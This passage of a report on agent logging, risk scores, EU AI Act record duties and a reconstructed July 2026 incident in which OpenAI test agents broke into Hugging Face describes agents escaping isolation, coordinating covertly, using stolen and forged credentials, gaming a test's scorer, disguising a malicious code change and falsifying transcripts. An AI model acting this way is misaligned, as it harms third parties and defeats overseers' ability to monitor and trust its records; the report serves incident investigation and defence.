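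These alarms work best when a problem changes the pattern of actions in a run. *TrajAD* (2026) lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions as common anomalies, and at least the last two leave visible traces. But *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission looks like ordinary text and tool use. If claims-helper doesn't check whether a policy has expired, its run may look more normal than one in which it checks twice.

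The next table applies some of these error rates to the 100,000 runs with ten harmful ones:

| Detector | Harmful runs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Example above: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| XGBoost on RAS-Eval (Zavrak) | 9 | 7,100 |
| Best method on ATBench (Zavrak) | 6 | 21,100 |
| CURA (Kumar and colleagues) | 4 | 6,600 |

The last row probably overstates how well CURA detects harmful runs, because CURA detects failed tasks and a harmful run may complete its task. A company could adjust each threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more harmful runs. None of these detectors is accurate enough to stop agents on its own at this scale.

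### New agents and new models

A new agent has no history from which to build a baseline. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* describes Learning Mode, which handles this by suppressing behavioural alerts for agents with too little activity, including those that have been inactive for a while. A separate detection looks for malicious behaviour during Learning Mode. Microsoft doesn't explain how that detection works or how much activity is enough.

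Some agents might never leave Learning Mode, because a company that creates a new identity for each task and deletes it an hour later never lets one build up a history. The company could start each new agent with the combined profile of similar agents. Entra already groups them, because every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that sets its configuration. Fixed rules are also valuable in the first weeks because they work from the first call.

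An agent's behaviour can change suddenly when its supplier updates the model. *AutoSpec* (2026), a study of agents that write and verify software, compared the tool calls of several models. With Claude Opus 4.5, 18.6% of calls fell in a phase in which the agent mainly used external tools through the Model Context Protocol, compared with 2.8% with Opus 5.5. A detector trained on one version might repeatedly flag the other, even without an attack.

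Smaller changes have the same effect. When a medical agent in *EATS* (2026) received evidence about how reliable its tools were for the case at hand, the probability that it would use its question-answering tool twice in a row rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Under the old baseline, each repeat would score 4.3 bits, and repeats would be more than three times as common.

CURA's limit on false alarms also holds only while successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so Kumar and colleagues require recalibration after a change. Before an update, the insurance company could rerun a few hundred recorded tasks with the new model in a test environment and build a new baseline from the results. It should keep the old baseline, because scores from before the update can only be interpreted against it.

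### Small amounts of harm from many agents

Scoring each agent separately may miss harm that comes from many agents at once, as it can in attacks like the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Suppose 100 agents each read an average of 40 customer files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. One day, each agent reads five extra files and sends them to the same outside address. Each agent's count is only one standard deviation above its average, which is common.

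Together, however, they read 500 more files than the expected 4,000. If the agents' workloads vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √100 = 50, so the total is ten standard deviations above what was expected. But real workloads aren't independent, because all the agents would read more files after a hailstorm, for example. The shared outside address is better evidence, so the company should also add up activity by destination, credential and blueprint.

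### When a score has consequences

Once a high score can stop an agent, its developers have a reason to lower the score, and the easiest way may not make the agent safer. Entra counts failed access attempts as a sign of risk, so a developer whose agent often fails could give it broader permissions. The failures would stop and the score would fall, but the agent would then have more access than it needs, like the one at PocketOS. A company that rewards teams for low scores should therefore check how they achieved them, for example by reviewing each agent's permissions in the credential ledger.

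A person whose account looks risky can prove their identity and continue, but Microsoft states that the only control available for an agent using its own identity is to block access. Other Microsoft guidance rates the effect on users as low because the rule blocks only anomalous agents and "legitimate agents are unaffected". That would be true only if legitimate agents never behaved unusually. An agent that handles claims may need to sign in more often and use unfamiliar resources after a hailstorm, when the company needs it most.

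In the earlier example, stopping every flagged run interrupts about 1,000 harmless runs to prevent nine harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful run is at least roughly 111 times as bad as an interruption, which is plausible for a run that could delete a database but not for one that could send a badly worded reminder. The calculation also understates the harm of blocking, because Entra blocks an identity rather than a single run. If 50 runs share claims-helper's identity, one false alarm can stop them all, some perhaps after making a payment but before recording it.

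A better first response to a moderately high score is to hold the agent's irreversible actions for approval and let its other actions proceed. The company would have to build this into its own tools or gateway. The company can reserve automatic blocking for known attack patterns and the most dangerous permissions.

### What to store with a score

A bare "high" in a log is of little use six months later. Anyone who has to explain or contest a score needs enough information to calculate it again. For the run with ten bits of surprise, the company could store:

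| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, run, user and credential | claims-helper; run 52; M. Okafor; T-940 | Whose work the score concerns |
| Times | Last action 14:02:10; score 14:02:11; alert opened 14:20 | Whether anyone could have acted in time |
| Score, level and boundary | 10.0 bits; high; high starts at 9 bits | Why the level was high |
| Version of the scoring method | 2.3 | Whether today's method would give the same result |
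| Agent's model and tools | Model version; list of eight tools | Whether the baseline fitted the agent |
| Baseline | March to May; 90 cases per step; hash of the table | What counted as normal |
| Reasons | 1.0, 2.3 and 6.6 bits, with links to the timeline | Which step raised the score |
| Error rates | Catches 90%; wrongly flags 1%; tested in June | How much weight the score deserves |
| Response | Rule 4 held the next email; L. Brandt released it at 14:31 | What the score caused |
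| Challenge | Who objected, their evidence and the decision | Whether the score was wrong |

If a challenge succeeds, the company should add a corrected score and keep the original. Without the original score, nobody could later understand why the rule held the email.

Entra's log covers part of this list. Microsoft documents fields that include the agent, the times of the activity and its detection, the type and level of risk, its current state and a short explanation. There is no specific field for the version of the calculation, the baseline or the agent's model, although a general field for additional information could hold them. Entra keeps risk detections for up to 90 days, so a company that expects disputes after that has to export them.

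Polyclaw stores more of the reasons for a score, including each call's arguments, result and matched patterns. But its documented fields don't include the version of the pattern list, so a reader can't tell whether a call scored low because it was harmless or because the list didn't yet include the relevant pattern. Polyclaw describes its log as tamper-evident because the software only adds entries, but adding entries this way doesn't by itself reveal a direct edit to the file.

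A company shouldn't fill the gaps by asking a language model to explain an old score. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the best model in the main comparison identified the decisive mistake in only 45% of 126 failed runs, and two newer models identified it in 45% to 50%.

An employee may have the most reason to object, since Entra attributes an agent's risky activity to the user it acts for. Suppose the third step in run 52 had used the new address tool, which IT had installed that morning, instead of an export. Okafor could use the full entry to show that 6.6 of the ten bits came from a tool that couldn't have appeared in the baseline, but could do little more than deny wrongdoing if given only the word "high" and a sentence about unusual activity.

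## The EU AI Act: what must be logged, how long it is kept and who may read it

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require companies to keep logs from some AI systems for at least six months, whereas Microsoft keeps Entra's risk detections for up to 90 days. Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

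None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use when the duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that replaces an agent's language model could lose the exemption if the replacement counts as a significant change.

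### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems cover them, so an agent has to meet the logging duties only if its use makes it high-risk.

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In insurance, for example, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Claims-helper handles car repairs, so it probably falls outside Annex III, as would a coding agent like the one at PocketOS. Both can do serious damage, but the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, regardless of the credentials they hold.

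Some agents with a listed use are also exempt because they pose no significant risk. An agent that only sorts applications into folders might be exempt, but not one that profiles the applicants. The provider must document its assessment that the agent is exempt before selling it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

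General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes such a use. This could cover many office agents, because an agent that can read an insurance claim can usually read a job application too. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

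A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If the insurance company starts using claims-helper to rank job applicants, it changes the agent's purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including logging under Article 12. It may then need the original supplier's technical help to add that logging. Under the 2026 amendment, the supplier must help unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The company should check for such a clause before it uses an agent for a new purpose.

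### What Article 12 leaves open

The law, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with the new dates, requires a system to be able to log events relevant to its risks, to unplanned changes in it and to monitoring by the provider and deployer. It lists specific items only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

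| Record | What the Act requires of high-risk systems | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credential ledger | Nothing specific | Whether an agent needs its own identity, and whether to log the token and the user behind a request |
| Execution timeline | The ability to log events relevant to risks, unplanned changes and monitoring | Whether that means every tool call, and whether to include arguments, refusals, approvals and causes |
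| Behavioural risk score | Human overseers must be able to detect anomalies | Whether to calculate a score, how accurate it must be and whether to keep it |

The vague wording is reasonable because Article 12 also covers medical scanners and exam software, for which a list of tool-call fields would make little sense. But it also means two suppliers of similar agents can keep very different logs and both believe they comply.

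Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record. Whether a deployer can legally turn logging off may depend on the provider's instructions, which the deployer must follow. According to the Act's original text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, those instructions must describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider that wants complete logs should therefore instruct deployers to keep logging on.

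None of the three logging provisions requires tamper-evident logs. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, which does not cover a company that edits its own log. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter on this point but not binding. Sharif's rule that software must log a high-risk system's payments before they happen also goes beyond Article 12.

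*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is good advice for designing a log but less convincing as an interpretation of the law, because legislators required the names of human reviewers in biometric systems and could have done the same elsewhere.

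*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The point about drift has some support in Article 12, under which logs should help identify unplanned changes that affect compliance. A log of individual errors might not reveal such a change, but comparing an agent's usual sequences of tool calls before and after a model update could. A behavioural baseline may therefore be useful for compliance, even though the Act never mentions one.

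Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. In a chapter based on drafts from September 2026, Zhao describes guidance on logging as still in preparation and reports that the available drafts don't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Once the standard is finished, a company could rely on it as proof of compliance in the EU only after the EU had published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

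### Six months, but not for every record

Suppose the insurance company rents hiring-helper, an agent that ranks job applicants and emails those it rejects. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so both the company and the supplier will have to keep logs. But Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates, and each party has to keep only those under its control.

| Log | Who controls it | Does the six-month minimum apply? |
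|---|---|---|
| Hiring-helper's log on the company's computers | Insurance company | Yes, under Article 26(6) |
| Hiring-helper's log on the supplier's computers | Supplier | Yes, under Article 19 |
| Web searches that the model's maker runs on its own servers | Model's maker | Unclear if the maker isn't also hiring-helper's provider |
| Tokens issued by the authorization server | Insurance company | Probably not, because the server isn't part of the AI system |
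| Emails delivered by the mail gateway | Insurance company | Probably not, for the same reason |

The last two rows matter most to an auditor. An auditor could find an email in the gateway's log that hiring-helper failed to record, but the company could apparently delete that log after a week and still comply with Article 26(6). The company should keep these independent records for at least as long as the agent's own log.

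For the third row, the provider can use a contract. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include copies of the search logs. This rule exempts most free, open-source components, so the provider has to record their activity itself.

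Six months is also only a minimum, because both articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose. If hiring-helper rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028 and the company keeps logs for exactly six months, the log will be gone by the time the applicant complains in August. The company should keep logs for at least as long as applicants can bring a discrimination claim. Under a separate rule, financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which can mean keeping them longer.

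Other periods in the Act are much longer. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems, can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement. A company that deletes its logs after six months could therefore face a fine four years later without the evidence to defend itself.

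A log is also of little use if nobody can find it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A company can test retrieval by asking an employee who didn't set up the log to find everything the agent did on one day last month.

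### Erasing a customer from the log

A full timeline can contain customers' medical details, employees' instructions and passwords that the agent came across. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and to delete it when they no longer need it. Article 17 also lets people demand that a company erase their data in certain cases.

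The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where the law requires a company to keep the data. The sensible reading is that hiring-helper's operator should keep the events it needs under Article 12 and avoid storing personal details that add nothing to them. Claims-helper isn't high-risk, so the company can't cite the AI Act to refuse a customer's erasure request, but it could still keep data it needs for a legal claim.

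Suppose claims-helper emailed a customer, A. Novak, on 4 March 2026. In November, Novak asks the company to erase the email from its log. The claim is closed, nobody disputes it and no other law requires the company to keep the email, so the company has to erase it. But the entry is part of a hash chain, and changing it would break every later check.

The company can avoid this problem if it separated the content from the chain when it wrote the entry. It should also have combined the content with a random value r before hashing:

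```
content hash = H(r || content)
```

| Part of the entry | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Time, agent, run and tool | 10:22:05; claims-helper; run 61; `send_email` | Same |
| Content | Novak's address and the text of the email | Deleted |
| Random value r | 32 random bytes | Deleted |
| Content hash | 52be | Same |
| Hash of the previous entry | d07a | Same |

The chain includes the content hash but not the content, so it still passes verification after the erasure. The company then adds an entry that gives the date of the erasure, the reason and who approved it. An auditor can see that the company deleted content from run 61 and why, and that the rest of the entry hasn't changed.

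Without the random value r, nobody can identify the email by hashing likely ones until one matches 52be. A secret key protects hashed addresses in the same way. The company has to delete r too, because anyone who had it could test guesses against the hash.

The remaining hash therefore reveals almost nothing about Novak, but the rest of the entry might. Run 61 also appears in the credential ledger, next to the number of Novak's file, and in the mail gateway's log, next to Novak's address. The shared run number that helps investigators also links the entry to Novak, so the company has to delete the personal data in those records too, including in backups and copies it has given to auditors.

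Erasure also removes evidence. An auditor could no longer tell from the entry whether claims-helper sent the email to the right person, and Zhao's method would classify that email as undecidable. The company could reduce this loss by giving Novak a copy of the content and r before deleting them. Novak could then prove at any time what the log had contained, because only the original content and r produce 52be.

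A dishonest company might use erasure to remove embarrassing entries. An auditor should compare the erasure entries with customers' actual requests and ask about any deletion without a matching request or scheduled deadline.

Keeping the hash and deleting the content is a good solution overall, but the company has to plan for it. Write-once storage suits the chain but not readable content, because nobody can delete it there. The company should store only the hashes there, or encrypt each event separately, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, and destroy the key when the content has to be deleted.

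### Monitoring staff through their agents

An agent's log also records what its users do. The entries for claims-helper show when M. Okafor starts work, how many claims Okafor handles and which instructions Okafor has to repeat. The approval entries show how long L. Brandt spends on each approval. A manager could use this data to rank employees, although the company collected it to investigate incidents.

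The AI Act offers some protection. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But this duty doesn't cover claims-helper, and where it applies, it requires notice only of the system, not of everything its log contains.

The company could face stricter rules if it used AI to analyse the log, because Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that scores agents for signs of compromise has a different purpose. But if the company used the same tool to decide which employees work carelessly, the tool could become a high-risk system and the company could become its provider. This misuse is a real risk because Entra attributes an agent's suspicious activity to the user it acts for, so its reports already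 list employees.

The amended Act lets EU countries keep or introduce stronger protections for workers, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when its company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

An employer could replace employees' names in the timeline with codes and keep the key in a separate list. The security team could work with the codes and look up a name only after an incident, with a second person's approval and a record of the lookup. This keeps the link between agent and person, which Surapani and colleagues consider essential for accountability, but makes casual monitoring harder. The codes offer less protection in a small team, because colleagues can often tell who handled a claim.

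### Who can demand to see the logs

| Who asks | What they can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (deployer) | Instructions for collecting and reading a high-risk system's logs | Needs a contract to get logs that the supplier holds |
| Customer or job applicant | Notice that a high-risk Annex III system helps make decisions about them; their own personal data under the GDPR | No general right to the full log |
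| National regulator | Logs that the provider of a high-risk system controls; the deployer's cooperation | Must give reasons when it asks the provider for logs |
| AI Office | The same, plus inspections, copies of records and orders to preserve data | Covers only some AI systems |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract or the authority that appoints the auditor allows | No separate right under the logging provisions |

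The GDPR is usually a customer's best legal basis for seeing these records, and it applies whether or not the agent is high-risk. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bank's customer could find out when and why employees had looked at the customer's data, but normally not which employees. By the same reasoning, Novak should be able to learn when and why claims-helper opened Novak's file. Naming the agent seems acceptable because, unlike Okafor, it has no privacy to protect.

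Regulators can get logs more easily than source code. Under Article 21, a provider must give a national authority access to its logs after a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows access to source code only if the authority needs it to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Making logs easier to get makes sense for agents, since source code wouldn't show which customer an agent emailed.

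The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office more detailed powers to enter a company's premises, copy or seal its records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. If the Office demands information by formal decision, an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. A preservation order can't bring back a log the company has already deleted, so the Office would have to act within months of an incident.

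The AI Office's powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as border control. If OpenAI sold hiring-helper, the Office would supervise OpenAI, but a national authority would supervise the insurance company that uses the system. Each authority would start with half of the hiring-helper logs listed in the table. The amendment requires the authorities to cooperate, but they can match the two halves only if the logs share run numbers.

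An outside auditor's access depends on who appoints it. The AI Office can appoint independent auditors to help it with the systems it supervises. An auditor hired by a company can see only what the contract allows, and the same applies to METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

The United States has a voluntary counterpart, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

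These deadlines concern auditors, safety teams and controls, and set no period for keeping logs. The standards due in January are the natural place for rules on agents' records, if the accord is to cover them. Until then, each auditor will have to negotiate which records to see, and should ask for logs that the agents don't write themselves. An advantage of the accord is that its auditors should be in place almost a year before the EU's logging duties begin.

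### Logs that nobody reads in time

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

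In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Both companies could later describe what their agents had done, so they presumably had some record. A six-month minimum would have kept the logs long enough in both cases. With a 90-day limit, an entry from early June would have disappeared in early September, around the time the Australian government found out. But keeping the logs longer would not have made anyone read them sooner.

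The EU's reporting rules might not have helped either. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 gives providers at most 15 days to report, and less for the worst incidents, counted from when they become aware of the incident. A company that doesn't read its logs can stay unaware for months. Deployers must also monitor their high-risk systems, so ignoring the logs altogether would probably break the law, but the Act doesn't specify how often they must check them.

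These rules also apply only to high-risk systems, and a false tip that lands in a spam folder would probably not count as a serious incident. Even when a report is required, it goes to the authorities and the companies involved, not to the owner of the website the agent used.

A company can set its own review deadlines according to how much harm an action could do. Software could list every form that an agent submits to an unapproved website, and an employee could check the list each day. The submission to the police site would have been on the next morning's list, even if nothing else about the run had looked unusual. The company should also record when someone reviewed each item and when it informed the website's owner, so that it can tell whether a delay came from noticing the action late or reporting it late.

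## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: one incident pieced together from several records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents.

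Neither company could explain the incident alone. Hugging Face had logs of what the intruder did on its systems but didn't know whose agents were behind it. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI hadn't connected its transcripts of their work with the attack. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later studied those transcripts for an outside inquiry, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

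### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents, but they could all reach Artifactory, a server on OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. The agents used it to exchange messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet.

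The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve their task as intended looked for another way to pass. They found credentials online that Hugging Face users had exposed. From 11 to 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its internal infrastructure. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

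Hugging Face reports in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

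### Shared, exposed and forged credentials

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, so its log entries couldn't show which workload had made a request. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after discovering unauthorised administrator access to the server. Agents still started a new message board on 8 July, because this required only the permissions for installing packages.

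To find out who had written a message on the new board, Wijk and colleagues had to search the transcripts for the matching action. The agents used names they had made up, and the researchers first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in messages and in agents' reasoning, was a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. Two agents with the same task had used it in their names. If each agent had needed its own credential to write to Artifactory, the server could have recorded the author of every message.

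Hugging Face also had a shared credential. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a service that connected several groups of computers had full administrator rights on them because of a configuration error, and the agents obtained its credential on 11 July. A ledger entry that listed the credential's purpose next to its actual scope could have exposed the error beforehand, as it could have for Jer Crane's token at PocketOS.

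The credentials the agents found on the internet are harder to record in a ledger because nobody had issued them to the agents. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials in what appears to be the same episode. A list of the credentials OpenAI had given its agents would have included none of these, and a log of account activity at Hugging Face would have pointed to their owners. Hugging Face was better placed than OpenAI to find them early because the dataset was on its own platform.

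The agents also obtained signing keys at both companies. A server signs the tokens it issues with such a key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens that the server will accept. A forged token has no issue entry in a credential ledger, but its use may appear in a service's log. An investigator should look for tokens that a service accepted but no authorization server issued. The same comparison works for accounts. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

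Cancelling forged tokens one by one doesn't help while the signing key remains valid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. A ledger should therefore list signing keys as well as tokens, and show which tokens depend on each key.

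### How two credentials linked the investigations

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had kept data and credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them (replaced them and disabled the old ones) while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

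The match was a strong clue but not proof, because if the two credentials came from a public dataset, a second attacker could also have found them. OpenAI's report concludes only that the match made a shared incident possible. Hugging Face then reported that the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation. An unrelated attacker would probably not have left traces of an OpenAI research server.

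The comparison worked because Hugging Face knew which credentials it had rotated and why. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had also begun to rotate other secrets as a precaution. If its records had contained only dates, "already rotated" could have meant either that an attacker had taken the credential or that Hugging Face had rotated it as a precaution. A ledger therefore needs to record the reason for each revocation.

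Companies could make such comparisons without sending each other working credentials. OpenAI could have hashed each credential it found and sent the hashes to Hugging Face, which could have compared them with hashes of the credentials it had rotated. This wouldn't have revealed the connection much sooner, because OpenAI had to find the files first.

### Hugging Face's timeline of 17,613 actions

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from logs that the agents had left in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. A customer of the cloud company Modal had made the sandbox publicly accessible, and the agents had taken it over and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs. It then matched the commands in them with entries in its own logs.

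Hugging Face's animated replay of the timeline gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 clusters averaging roughly three each. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The busiest day was Saturday, 11 July, with 7,677 actions (44% of the total).

The total counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered from the retrieved logs and its own systems. The retrieved logs came from a computer that the agents controlled, so they are most reliable where Hugging Face's own entries confirm them. There was less to check them against for the first two days. The security company Anzenna's blog post *the agent was cheating on a test* states that all 4,914 actions from those days took place before the agents touched Hugging Face. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI describes an agent checking exposed Hugging Face accounts on 10 July. But Hugging Face's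 own logs probably couldn't have recorded most of the early actions.

Hugging Face needed AI to read the material and first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

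According to noze, the first automatic search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, because the agents had encoded much of their data. Decoding the data revealed the rest. A company that had stopped after the first search could have left three quarters of the exposed credentials in use.

Hugging Face also inferred from the timeline that "the agent" wanted to steal the test's solutions, which later evidence only partly supports. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found hundreds of agents whose main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the right answer but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Downloading datasets related to the test fits both explanations. The reasoning is the better evidence here because the agents wrote it during the attack, although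 it may not describe what drove them.

### The outside researchers' transcripts and messages

Wijk and colleagues worked with two datasets from OpenAI, one of which was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Many entries were fragments of larger files, and the researchers pieced these together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The second set contained about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers questioned how complete this selection was, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, some of which were in the first batch.

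The transcripts gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. For events close together, the messages are a better guide to the order than the estimated times, because an agent that used a credential from the message board must have read the message first.

To test for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost recent activity when an agent's computing environment was reset.

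Even if the researchers had matched every message in their sample of 100 to an author, 3% of all messages could still have had no match, because a sample that size would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test also can't detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board.

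The message board was also an incomplete record, because agents communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services too. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. The researchers consider this plausible but didn't check it carefully. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide access to the infrastructure on which Artifactory ran, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before then. The researchers think this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

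About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, all of them seemingly small in scale.

### $400,000 worth of unreliable readers

Three people couldn't have read this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. All 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work for one person.

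The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the credits also paid for analysing the messages. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers couldn't fully check either.

Some of the errors they did catch were serious. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one episode, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and a third AI agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

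Small changes in a question could also change the answer considerably. When the researchers asked how many agents had shown an interest in altering their transcripts, the answer was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones. A reader who sees only one of these numbers may mistake it for a simple count.

The choice of model made matters worse. The AI agents that analysed the data ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, at least on the most important findings. Hugging Face's experience suggests that investigators should test beforehand whether such a model will refuse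 to read attack logs.

Conclusions that rest on several kinds of evidence are the safest. Both the messages and the transcripts show that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, and Hugging Face's logs confirm the break-in. Finer details, such as the share of messages devoted to a particular project, depend on how an AI sorted the messages.

### Three alerts about the same server

OpenAI received three relevant alerts, two before it launched the test runs that led to the attack and one after the attack was over:

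| Date | What raised the alert | What responders concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
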